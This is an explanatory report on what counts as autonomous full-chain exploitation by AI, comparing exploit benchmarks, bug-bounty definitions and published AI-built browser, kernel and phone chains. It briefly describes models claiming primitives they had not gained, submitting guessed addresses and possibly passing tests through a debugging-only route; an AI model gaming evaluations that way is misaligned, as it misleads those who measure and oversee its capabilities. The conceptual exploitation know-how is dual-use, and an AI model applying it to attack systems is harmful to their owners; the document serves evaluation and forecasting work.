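# What counts as autonomous full-chain exploitation by AI, and how much humans still do

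## Exploits, defences and the claim in dispute

An exploit is a program or input that uses one or more software flaws to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running code on someone else's computer. Browsers, phones and operating systems now have several layers of defence, so an attacker who wants full control usually has to join several exploits into a chain, with each stage making the next possible. This used to be slow work for a few specialists. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), an account of one such chain from the security company XBOW, estimates that before language models, a complete chain against Google's Chrome browser took a team of four people six to nine months. During 2026, AI developers and security firms began to publish chains that language models had built wholly or in part. Forecasters now argue over whether AI can "autonomously build a full exploit chain",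 and they often mean different things by each of those words.

Two results from the spring of 2026 show how this happens. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times against the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs inside web pages. In May, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reported that seven models had achieved a total of 369 successes on a large set of exploit-writing tasks. When the researchers reran the tasks the models had solved, this time with standard defences switched on, they counted 69 successes.

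The two findings are compatible because the Firefox exploits ran against a test program that imitated part of the browser and left out its sandbox and other layered defences. Read alone, the April result suggests that AI can write browser exploits, and the May result suggests that ordinary defences stop most of what AI writes. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. Newer scores like this one also mean little unless the reader knows which defences were on.

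### From flaw to exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break a security rule. Some are logic errors, such as a login page that admits a person without a password when given an unusual combination of inputs. The serious ones in browsers and operating systems often involve memory corruption. A running program keeps its data in numbered cells of memory. Programmers write most browser and operating system code in languages such as C and C++, which leave them responsible for keeping each piece of data within its own cells. If a check is missing, a specially crafted input can make the program write past the end of one piece of data and overwrite the data next to it. The program usually then crashes, but if the overwritten data determined what the program would do next, whoever crafted the input can influence what it does.

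A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is present, often by crashing the program, without achieving an attacker's goal. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that it shows a bug is reachable or reproducible, but not whether anyone could use the bug to do harm.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit can be hard, and sometimes nobody manages it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that many services use. A crafted video can make FFmpeg write a few bytes where it should not and crash, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this into a working exploit. The model also found a more promising flaw in software that separates a cloud provider's customers on shared machines, but it failed to produce a working exploit there too.

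An exploit has to achieve the attacker's goal. In an earlier Firefox test, Anthropic required the model to read and write a file on the target system, as a real attacker would. Many tests of AI models have required less. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that existing tests count a crash as successful exploitation, which hides the hard part of the work.

### Mitigations, sandboxes and privileges

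Nobody finds every vulnerability, so software makers add defences called mitigations, which make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. One mitigation, address randomisation, places a program's code and data at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where anything is. The attacker then usually needs a second vulnerability that reveals the layout before the first is of much use.

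A stack canary is a secret value that sits in memory next to the address where a program will resume after finishing a subtask. An attacker who overwrites that address can send the program elsewhere, but an overflow that reaches it normally damages the canary too. The program checks the canary before it resumes and stops if the value has changed.

How much these defences matter depends on the target. In FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, Mythos Preview took full control of a machine over the network through a single memory-corruption flaw. The affected code had no canary, and FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel, the core of the operating system. As of April, the same model had also found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel but had not managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. By October,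 an unreleased Anthropic model had built an exploit that takes over certain Linux servers from across the network. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes this attack and four others.

Other defences limit the damage after an attack has partly worked. Separation of privileges gives each part of a system only the rights it needs. An ordinary user's program cannot read another user's private files or alter the kernel, while the administrator account, which many systems call root, has far wider rights. A sandbox applies the same idea to a component that attackers are likely to reach first, limiting what they can touch if they take it over. Browsers sandbox the code that handles web pages because the pages come from strangers. Phones confine each app similarly.

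### A browser with two boundaries

Suppose a user of an invented browser, Alder, opens a web page that an attacker controls, and the page contains a script. Alder's script engine runs the script and keeps the page's objects in a walled-off region of memory. The wall around that region is the inner boundary. The engine is part of a larger process that displays the page, and the operating system blocks that process from opening the user's files or starting other programs. That restriction is the outer boundary, which separates the process from the rest of the computer.

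Suppose the script engine has a memory-corruption vulnerability. At the least, the attacker's page can crash the tab. With more work, the attacker can read and change anything inside the inner boundary, but that region holds little besides the page's own objects. To cross the inner boundary, the attacker needs a second vulnerability, perhaps a place where the rest of the process wrongly trusts data from inside the region. The attacker can then run code in the process that displays the page, but still cannot open any documents on the computer. Crossing the outer boundary takes a third vulnerability, in the operating system or in a more privileged part of Alder. If Alder randomises its addresses and none of these three vulnerabilities reveals the layout, the attacker has to find a fourth that does.

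Chrome is built this way. The chain that Dolan-Gavitt describes used one vulnerability in the JavaScript engine, a second to leave the engine's walled-off memory and a third to leave the operating system's sandbox. Anthropic's October chain against Chrome used four. The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) that the extra flaw let the attacker learn the memory layout that address randomisation hides in the more privileged part of the browser.

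A chain also fails if any one of its links fails, so XBOW's team prepared backup routes that let them replace one component without rebuilding the rest. A complete chain is therefore much harder for an AI system than a single exploit. The system has to find several suitable flaws in the same version of the same product and use each one to get what the next one needs.

### Known flaws and unknown ones

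An n-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or fixed. A zero-day is one that the company or project responsible for the software does not yet know about. N-days stay dangerous because many systems have not yet received the fix, and attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days.

In tests of AI, the difference lies mostly in what the model is given at the start. Lee and Brumley's benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 n-days in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and supplies the fix for each, so the model has to build an exploit but doesn't have to find the flaw. In ExploitGym, the model receives an input that already triggers the flaw. A model may also have seen an n-day in its training data. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published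 walkthroughs.

OpenAI had a similar worry after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws. While working on those, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. A zero-day largely removes the doubt about whether the model remembered the flaw, because nobody had published it. The model also has to find the flaw itself, so a zero-day exploit is evidence of different abilities from an n-day exploit that does the same damage.

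### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To attack a program, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a loop. In this loop, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command based on that output. The model and its scaffold together make up an agent.

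Carlini and colleagues used a simple setup. They put the program and its source code in an isolated workspace with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially told it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them, repeating this until it either produced a bug report with a proof of concept or reported that there was no bug. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a bug. A final copy assessed whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

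The choice of scaffold can change the result. In Lee and Brumley's uniform scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited one V8 flaw far enough to control which instruction the program would run next, but not far enough to run its own code. With OpenAI's own command-line tool as the scaffold, the model ran its own code using the same flaw. A score therefore applies to the model combined with the tools and instructions it was given. People usually write the scaffold, and a count of what humans did during a run leaves that work out.

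### Five questions in one claim

The claim that "AI can autonomously build a full exploit chain" involves at least five questions. Two people can agree on everything that happened in a test and still disagree about the claim because they assume different answers to one of those questions.

1. What did the exploit achieve? Crashing a program, reading private data and running code of the attacker's choice are different outcomes. Anthropic's five October attacks cover all of them. The Windows attack knocks a server offline and can keep it down, the Safari attack lets a website read data from other sites where the user is signed in, and the Linux attack runs commands as root.

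2. How far did it reach? In Alder an attack may stop inside the inner boundary, get as far as the process that displays the page, or come out on the user's computer. Cheng and colleagues liken the top grade on ExploitBench to control of one browser tab, so Astra's perfect score there says nothing about the outer boundary. OpenAI has separate evidence on that point: in an assessment led by experts, Astra built a chain that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine.

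3. Against what target? The target may be the current release of a real product with its usual defences on, an old version, or a test program with some defences missing. Whether the agent had to find the flaws itself belongs here as well.

4. How reliably? This can mean how often one finished exploit works when someone launches it, or how often an agent that starts afresh manages to write one. An agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts may still write an exploit that works every time. An attacker who gets only one try at a victim cares a great deal about the finished exploit, and much less about how many failed runs came before it.

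5. What did people contribute? For XBOW's Chrome chain, AI agents searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the stages of the exploit, while the company's researchers picked targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. Dolan-Gavitt states this openly. Anthropic described its own October work as needing only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". That sounds like a far more independent system, and it may well be one, but The Hacker News pointed out that the company did not break down what a person did at each step. The vendors' published fixes confirm that many of the flaws were real. They cannot settle how much of each chain the model built on its own.

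## From a crash to a working primitive to running code

Published tests of AI differ in what they count as an exploit, so the first thing to establish about any result is what the exploit achieved. In some tests, the model succeeds if it crashes the target program. In others, it has to gain control over part of the program's memory or run its own code. People call all of these outcomes "exploits", so a reader who hears that a model exploited 80% of a set of vulnerabilities may wrongly assume that it broke into many systems.

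### What each stage has to show

Crash reproduction means producing an input that triggers a particular vulnerability and makes the program fail. A crash alone is weak evidence that the input reached the flaw, since programs crash for many other reasons. Testers therefore run the same input on both the flawed and the fixed version of the program. If only the flawed version fails, the input has reached the flaw. Some memory errors do no visible damage at the time, so testers often use a special build that halts and prints a report whenever the program touches memory it should not.

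A primitive is a controlled, reusable capability gained from a vulnerability, such as reading or writing memory of the attacker's choice. If a page's script in Alder, the invented browser, overwrites an unpredictable part of memory and crashes the tab, the attacker doesn't yet have a primitive. If the script can repeatedly write any number to any memory cell the attacker names, the attacker has a primitive called a controlled write. A fair test doesn't let the attacker choose the cell and number, because the attacker could then claim afterwards that an accidental write was intended.

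Code execution means that the computer runs instructions that the attacker chose and that the target's security rules should have prevented. The second condition matters for browsers because they routinely run scripts from untrusted web pages but limit what those scripts can do. An attacker achieves code execution in a browser by making the processor do something that the browser doesn't permit any script to do. Control-flow hijack comes just before this, when the attacker controls which instruction runs next but hasn't yet used that control to do anything useful.

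### Proofs of concept and their price

Browser security professionals already distinguish between these stages. Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, publishes *Security for Agents*, which advises AI agents that search its code for bugs. It separates proofs of concept from exploits by whether they achieve a malicious goal. A proof of concept must be harmless but have an effect that other people can observe. Chromium's developers ignore log messages because a program can print anything.

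What a proof of concept must show depends on the type of bug. For a flaw that might let an attacker run code in the process that displays web pages, it's enough to crash a test build in a way that reveals a memory error. The standard is much the same for a flaw in the browser's main process, which isn't sandboxed. In that case the researcher may even simulate having already taken over the page's process, so a proof of concept for a sandbox escape can be valid without an actual escape.

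Google also pays outsiders who report bugs in Chrome. It restructured the payments in August 2024 to encourage deeper research, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. The maximum payments in force in 2025, listed in Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, depended on how much the reporter had demonstrated and which part of the browser was at risk.

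| What the report demonstrates | Process that displays web pages | More privileged process, such as the network process | Process outside any sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: evidence that an input can trigger memory corruption | $7,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Memory corruption, in a high-quality report | $10,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Controlled write | $50,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Remote code execution | $55,000 | $85,000 | $250,000 |

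For bugs in the process that displays web pages, Google paid five times as much for a controlled write as for a well-documented crash. Going from a controlled write to running code raised the payment by only another tenth. Outside the sandbox, that last step nearly tripled it. The payments reflect what Google wanted to learn and how much harm each bug could do, so they show that it valued a controlled write far above a crash, but they don't measure difficulty. For V8 bugs, reporters who showed a crash without a write or code execution could get only the baseline amount.

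Google also runs a contest for V8. Lee and Brumley note that for every bug in their benchmark, the first person to submit a working code-execution exploit against the deployed version of V8 earns $10,000. The bug can already be public, so the reward is only for writing the exploit.

The 2025 table is now out of date. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reported in May that AI tools had brought a surge of submissions, many of them poor or of no practical use to an attacker. Google sharply cut the base reward for memory errors in Chrome, which is what a plain crash earns, to $500, with multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the bug. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google also began phasing out its bonuses for arbitrary reads and writes and for remote code execution, but kept the top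 reward of $250,000 for a full chain.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench, which they published in May 2026, to find out where a model stops on the way from a crash to running code. For each of 41 known V8 flaws, the agent receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, the fix and a set of debugging tools. It does not receive a proof of concept, although some of the fixes include a test that triggers the bug. The agent can submit attempts to a grading program as often as it likes. The grader checks for 16 separate capabilities, or flags, in five tiers:

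- Coverage (two flags): the input runs the function and the lines of code that the fix changed.
- Triggering (three flags): the input makes the flawed version fail in a way the fixed version does not, by any of three measures.
- Engine-level primitives (four flags): the agent can locate and forge objects, and read and write memory, inside the walled-off region where V8 keeps a page's objects.
- General-purpose primitives (five flags): the agent can read and write memory anywhere in the process, and can work out where three important regions lie despite address randomisation.
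- Control (two flags): the agent can redirect the program to an address it did not know in advance, and can run its own code.

In Alder's terms, an agent crosses the inner boundary when it moves from engine-level to general-purpose primitives. None of the flags involves the outer boundary.

A language model can easily claim a primitive it has not gained, so the grader sets a fresh random challenge each time. To test a read, it hides a random number in memory and checks whether the submission can return it. To test code execution, it draws a random label, which the submission must attach to the running program through a request to the operating system that no script can make. The grader does this three times, rearranging memory in between, and gives credit only if the submission passes every round. Agents submitted 429 attempts that contained a guessed or previously leaked memory address as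 a fixed number, and none earned credit. These checks also stop a model from scoring with an old exploit memorised word for word, but they do not stop it from remembering general methods, which Lee and Brumley saw agents do.

Each run had a limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool use. The limit is in turns rather than time or money because companies' models differ widely in speed and price. Each model had three runs at each bug, and a flag counted if the model earned it in any of them, so the results describe the best a model could do in three tries. For five of the nine tested models, the table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model took to each stage in the main set of runs.

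| Model | Triggered the bug | Engine-level primitive | General-purpose primitive | Control-flow hijack | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits coverage because every model achieved it on at least 38 bugs, mostly by reading the fix. Cheng and colleagues report a higher figure for Mythos Preview, code execution on 21 bugs, because they also count a second set of runs in which the test program sent the model reminders.

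The gap between models depends on which stage counts as success. Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs to GPT-5.5's 27, a clear lead but hardly a different class of ability, yet it ran code on 18 while GPT-5.5 did so on none. Gemini 3.1 Pro built engine-level primitives on more bugs than any other publicly available model but never got out of V8's walled-off region. Mythos Preview also failed at that boundary more often than at any other stage. It built primitives inside the region on 35 bugs and outside it on only 21, but it ran code on 18 of those 21.

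Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the weaker models, because failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left rather than clustering at the limit. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

Accounts of who carried out the Claude runs appear to conflict. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's makers to verify. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits and had no involvement in the measurements. This matters to readers who want fully independent evidence, but the automatic grading makes it less worrying than if a person had judged the results.

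### Primitives in operating system kernels

V8 is a single, heavily studied target. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test of agents on the Linux and Windows kernels. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks drawn from 40 known flaws. Each task names a flaw and requires one primitive. In the 25 Linux tasks, the agent must find where the kernel sits in memory, redirect the kernel to a given address, or read or overwrite a particular piece of kernel data. All 20 Windows tasks require a controlled write, which means writing a given value to a given kernel address.

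As in ExploitBench, the verifier draws new random targets and inspects the kernel itself, so the agent gets no credit for a crash or a confident report. Each combination of agent and model had one run per task, with at most 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows. Jang and colleagues ran every task in two settings. The agent had the description of the flaw and the fix in both settings, and a working proof of concept in only one.

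The best pairing was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.6. Without a proof of concept, it solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and 1 of the 20 Windows tasks. With one, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Across all eleven pairings, having a proof of concept raised the number of successes from 37 to 113 out of 495. A proof of concept helps an attacker a lot because it shows how to reach the flaw. Even with one, the agents failed more than three-quarters of the time because they could not turn the failure it caused into something they controlled.

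Jang and colleagues counted crashes as well as working primitives. On the Linux tasks without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 caused a kernel fault or a memory-error report on 21 and built the required primitive on 14. OpenAI's Codex agent caused a fault or report on 17 tasks with GPT-5.4 and on 17 with the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but built the primitive on 5 and 3 respectively. A test that counted only crashes would have rated the two OpenAI models as equal and not far behind Opus 4.6.

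The Windows tasks all required the same primitive, which no Linux task did, and agents had to work without the Windows kernel's source code, so we can't conclude from these numbers that Windows is much safer than Linux. KEX-bench also stops at the primitive, so solving all 45 tasks would not amount to taking over a machine.

The models in KEX-bench are older than Mythos Preview, but stronger models also produce fewer exploits than crashes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of flaws whose details became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest taking about 5.7 hours. From 18 Firefox fixes, it built eight exploits that ran code.

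In the Firefox engine test from April, the size of the gap between Anthropic's models depends heavily on whether partial success counts. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of known crash and five attempts at each. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the results, Opus 4.6 had at least some success in 15.2% of attempts and achieved full code execution in 0.8%. Mythos Preview had at least some success in 84.0% and achieved full code execution in 72.4%, which gives the count of 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview's success rate was therefore about five and a half times that of Opus 4.6 if partial success counts, and about ninety times if only full code execution does. Every attempt began with a known crash, so the test didn't measure the ability to find one.

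### CyberGym and later scores

CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark, stops at the crash, which is where the Firefox test began. It has 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent reads a description of a flaw and the program's code, and succeeds if it produces an input that reproduces the flaw by crashing the program. This helps defenders check whether a reported bug is real, but it doesn't require an exploit. Lee and Brumley point out that a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, can also trigger a bug.

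When CyberGym was published, the best agent scored about 20%. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 83.1% and Opus 4.6 had reached 66.6%, TechSpot reported. GPT-5.5 later scored 81.8%, according to the results site LLM Stats. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were almost level at reproducing bugs, but in ExploitBench's main set of runs, one of them got as far as running code on 18 V8 flaws and the other on none. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, argues that benchmarks like CyberGym misled people about the two models. Both scored close to the maximum, which left little room to show a difference between them.

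ExploitBench has since become saturated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 70% for Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on the same benchmark.

On ExploitBench's public leaderboard, the score is the average share of the flags that a model earns, not the share of bugs it exploits, as Epoch AI explains. Coverage, triggering and engine-level primitives account for nine of the 16 flags, so a model could score 56% without leaving V8's walled-off region. If it earned every flag except code execution on every bug, it would score 94% and have no working exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 78.5% therefore does not mean that it exploited 78.5% of the bugs. Only Astra's 100% shows how many bugs a model exploited, because that score requires running code on all 41.

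OpenAI assembled a newer set of V8 bugs because it feared the old ones had leaked into training data. On the newer set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Memory of the older bugs may explain part of the drop, and the newer bugs may be harder. Part of it could also come from a difference in measurement, since OpenAI discusses the newer set in terms of how often the models ran code, which is a stricter measure than the average share of flags. For a forecaster, 39% is the more informative number because it measures how Astra did on bugs it was less likely to have seen. Astra achieved that score with OpenAI's usual safeguards off, and the public version refuses to write exploits.

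### Control without a crash, and crashes without control

Some vulnerabilities give an attacker control without causing a crash. V8 speeds up scripts by translating them into machine code as they run, and a flaw in the translator can make it produce code that does the wrong thing. Nothing breaks at that moment, so crash detectors and memory-error detectors miss it. Lee and Brumley found that these bugs rarely caused crashes and that no publicly available model built a primitive from one. Mythos Preview reached code execution on three of them. In one run on a different type of bug, it demonstrated reading and writing inside the walled-off region before producing its first crash.

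An attacker can exploit a logic error without a crash or a memory primitive. For example, Chromium's developers accept a report that one website can spy on another only if the proof of concept actually does so, such as by obtaining the other site's cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in. This proof of concept is nearly the same program as the exploit, and the main difference is whose cookie it takes. It is therefore safer to define reproduction as causing an observable effect that the flaw explains, with a crash being the most familiar example.

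Other crashes can never give an attacker control. Chromium's developers list several kinds that they do not treat as security bugs. A program may run out of memory, or try to use an address close to zero, where there is nothing to read or change. It may also shut itself down as a defence when a built-in check fails. An agent could produce hundreds of these crashes without finding a vulnerability.

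Experts are sometimes wrong, though, when they rule out further exploitation of a bug. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which experienced exploit writers judged that a bug could take an attacker only so far, and Mythos Preview then went well beyond that point. For a similar reason, when one of V8's internal debugging checks fails, Chromium's developers assume that the cause is a security bug until they are confident that it is not.

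Sometimes a crash is all the attacker wants. Chromium does not count a page that hangs the browser as a security bug, since the user can close the tab and carry on, but a server outage is more serious for the company that depends on the server. One of Anthropic's October attacks knocks a Windows server offline, and that crash is an exploit if an exploit is defined as something that achieves an attacker's goal. Whether a crash counts therefore depends on what the attacker wanted, so a forecast should name the goal before anyone judges whether a model has met it.

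These cases make it hard to defend treating the stages as a strict sequence. Lee and Brumley write that each tier strictly enables the next, but they also tell the agents in the test that they may pursue a higher tier without first reaching every lower one. That instruction fits the evidence better. Flags also add up across submissions, so an agent may show that it can read memory with one program and write it with another without ever combining the two. But for code execution, a single submission has to do everything that running code requires.

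A model that runs its own code has found some route to control, whether or not it crashed the program on the way, but a crash alone leaves open whether such a route exists. Testers also disagree about what counts as running code. ExploitGym gives credit when the agent gets a particular helper program to run and reveal a secret, by almost any route through the intended flaw. ExploitBench requires the attacker's own instructions to run in the part of V8 that a malicious web page would have to reach. Lee and Brumley note that an agent could pass a test like ExploitGym's by misusing a feature meant only for debugging, a route that would not exist in a real browser.

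## What makes an exploit chain full

An exploit chain is full if it takes the attacker from their real starting position to a stated end point, crossing every security boundary in between.

In Alder, the invented browser, a chain from a web page to the visitor's computer is full if it crosses both the inner and outer boundaries. A chain that stops inside the page's process is partial, even if it was hard to build.

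Forecasters need to name the end point before they see a result. Otherwise, anyone can call any exploit chain full by declaring afterwards that its goal was wherever it stopped.

### Google's terms for Chrome

Google had to specify in advance where a full chain ends because it was offering money for one, so the conditions of its offer effectively define the term. In June 2023, it promised triple the usual reward, up to $180,000, for the first full chain against Chrome submitted in the following six months, and double the usual reward for later ones (Google, 2023).

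The exploit had to result in a "Chrome browser sandbox escape", meaning an escape from the process sandbox, Alder's outer boundary. Escaping only V8's walled-off memory would not have been enough, because the attacker would still be inside the process that displays the page.

The researcher also had to show "attacker control / code execution outside of the sandbox". This ruled out flaws that might allow an escape in theory and attacks that only crashed a more privileged part of the browser. Google didn't explain the slash, so it's unclear whether some kinds of control short of running code would have qualified. Researchers usually avoid the problem by making a web page open the computer's calculator, which is harmless but is something no web page should be able to do.

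The attack also had to work remotely, with "no or very limited reliance on user interaction". A browser exploit can't start until someone opens a web page, so a single visit presumably counted as very limited interaction. An attack that started from a program already running on the victim's computer would not have qualified.

Finally, the exploit had to work on a version of Chrome that Google was then distributing. Google releases Chrome through several channels at once, from Dev, an early test version, to Stable, which most people use. The announcement accepted Dev, but Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023) quotes wording from Google that lists only Beta, Stable and Extended Stable. An exploit that worked only on Dev would therefore have counted as a full chain only under the announcement's terms. XBOW's chain ran on Beta, which both versions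 of the terms allow.

The relevant date was the day the researcher first reported the flaws. A researcher could report them at once, let Google fix them and deliver the finished exploit later. Google asked people not to submit exploits built from flaws that were already public.

The announcement did not require administrator rights or control that survives a restart. A chain can therefore meet Google's standard for a full chain while giving the attacker only the rights of the person using the browser. Those rights are enough to read that person's documents, but usually not to alter the operating system.

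### Phones and persistence

A phone has more boundaries than Alder, and Google's payments for Android exploits depend on how many of them the attacker crosses. The highest payment, up to $1.5 million, is for a full chain that reaches the Titan M2, a separate security chip in Google's Pixel phones that protects some of their most sensitive secrets. The chain must work without the owner touching anything and have persistence, which means the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts. The same chain without persistence earns up to $750,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. These amounts date from May 2026.

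Persistence also doubled the top payment under Google's earlier Android rules, which listed these maximum rewards for running code:

| What the attacker reached | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Titan M chip, no action by the owner, with persistence | $1,000,000 |
| Titan M chip, no action by the owner, without persistence | $500,000 |
| Titan M chip, starting from an app on the phone, without persistence | $300,000 |
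| Kernel | $250,000 |
| Privileged process | $100,000 |

The second and third rows have the same end point, and neither requires persistence. Google paid $200,000 less when the attacker starts with an app on the phone, because that attacker doesn't need to find a way in.

Help Net Security describes the chain as the same one with or without persistence. That suggests treating persistence as an addition to a full chain, which a forecast can require or leave out. Which component the chain reaches matters more. One forecaster might take "a full chain on a Pixel" to mean control of the kernel, while another might take it to mean control of the security chip, and Google priced those two results very differently.

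### Why an exploit for a JavaScript engine is not enough

ExploitBench runs V8 as a stand-alone program with no process sandbox around it. An agent with a perfect score has therefore built the first part of a Chrome chain, but not the process-sandbox escape that Google required in 2023.

Anthropic drew the same distinction when it reported its early Firefox exploits, which worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. It called them "crude" and said Firefox's layered defences would have been effective against them. It also described the attack as "one necessary component of an end-to-end exploit", a description that also fits a good score on ExploitBench.

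The same engine exploit can give an attacker much more access in one program than in another. A post by the security company Hacktron describes using Anthropic's model Claude Opus to attack the chat application Discord, which contains a copy of Chrome's browser code. Discord's main window had no sandbox, so two flaws were enough for what the post calls a full chain. In Chrome, an attacker who got that far would still have been confined to the page's process.

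Even the Discord chain is full only if the attacker can already deliver a malicious script through Discord's website. The author notes that this would require a flaw in the site and leaves that problem to the reader, so the chain lacks the first step a stranger on the internet would need.

Some of Anthropic's Windows results also start partway through an attack. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from known kernel flaws, and Anthropic calls them "full exploit chains". Each began with an ordinary user's rights and ended with those of SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its most trusted programs. A dishonest employee could realistically start with an ordinary user's rights, as could someone who has already taken over a program on the machine. A forecast about remote attacks shouldn't count these exploits as full chains, because the attacker would first have to get onto the computer.

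### Anthropic's five chains of October 2026

Anthropic's October research post covers five "attack chains" against widely used software. The table applies the definition to each chain, using the effects and conditions that The Hacker News lists.

| Target | Starting position | What the attack achieved | Is it full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | A web page that the victim opens | Runs code on the computer, outside the sandbox | Yes |
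| Linux server | A network connection, with no login | Runs commands as root | Yes, though it may use only one flaw |
| Safari | A web page that the victim opens | Reads data from other sites where the victim is signed in | Not as a browser takeover |
| Android phone | The locked phone and a USB connection | Copies photos and other data | Only for an attacker who holds the phone |
| Windows server | A network connection | Crashes the server, repeatedly if desired | No |

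The Chrome attack is the clearest case. It opened the calculator on an ordinary Mac within seconds of a page loading, with no further clicks from the victim. It crossed both of Chrome's boundaries, started remotely and worked on an unmodified copy of the browser, so it appears to meet all of Google's 2023 conditions. Google fixed the flaws in Chrome 156 on October 20. Carlini and colleagues reported a similar, earlier attack in April, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview joined four browser flaws to escape both the page's process and the operating system's sandbox.

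Anthropic also reported 62 Chrome flaws that Google catalogued and fixed, 13 of them sandbox escapes. The escapes are evidence that the model can find flaws at the outer boundary, where engine benchmarks stop, but not that it built 13 full chains, since a researcher can report a valid sandbox escape without building the earlier stages.

The Linux attack required no action from anyone on the server and gave the attacker root access, which is complete control of the machine. The Chrome attack still needed a user to visit a web page, and it gave the attacker only that user's rights. The Linux attack worked only on servers that accepted connections over multipath TCP, a networking feature that lets one connection use several routes at once, and this limits how many servers are vulnerable.

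The Safari attack is harder to classify. It crossed the boundary between websites that stops a game site, for instance, from reading a visitor's email. Access to someone's email and bank account would be enough for many criminals. But The Hacker News doesn't report that the attacker ran code outside Safari's sandbox, so the attack doesn't meet Google's test for a browser chain. It would qualify under a forecast that named "read private data from another website" as its end point.

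The Android attack requires physical possession of the phone. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the phone as a locked Pixel 9. The chain is full for stealing data from a stolen phone, because the lock screen is a real security boundary and thieves are realistic attackers. It has little bearing on a forecast about remote attacks. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it reached the Titan chip. The Hacker News found no public record of the fix and relied on Anthropic's statement that Google had made one.

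The Windows attack can keep the server offline by crashing it repeatedly, but it doesn't let the attacker access the server's files or run anything on it. It therefore shouldn't count as a full chain.

Only two of the five attacks take control of the target remotely, and only the Chrome attack is certain to have done so by combining several flaws. A reader of Ticong's headline could reasonably count all five as full chains. Anthropic's own summary is more careful, since it mentions remote code execution "and other critical impacts".

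### One flaw or several

The Hacker News lists only one entry in the public vulnerability catalogue for the Linux attack, so a single flaw may have been enough. The FreeBSD attack from April definitely used only one flaw, which was sufficient for the whole attack.

Strictly, neither would be a chain, because a chain joins several stages. In 2023, Google addressed this problem for flaws that led straight to running code in one of Chrome's highly privileged processes. Such a flaw made a first-stage flaw unnecessary, but Google promised to add the payment for the first stage anyway, so that the researcher would not earn less than one who had used a longer chain.

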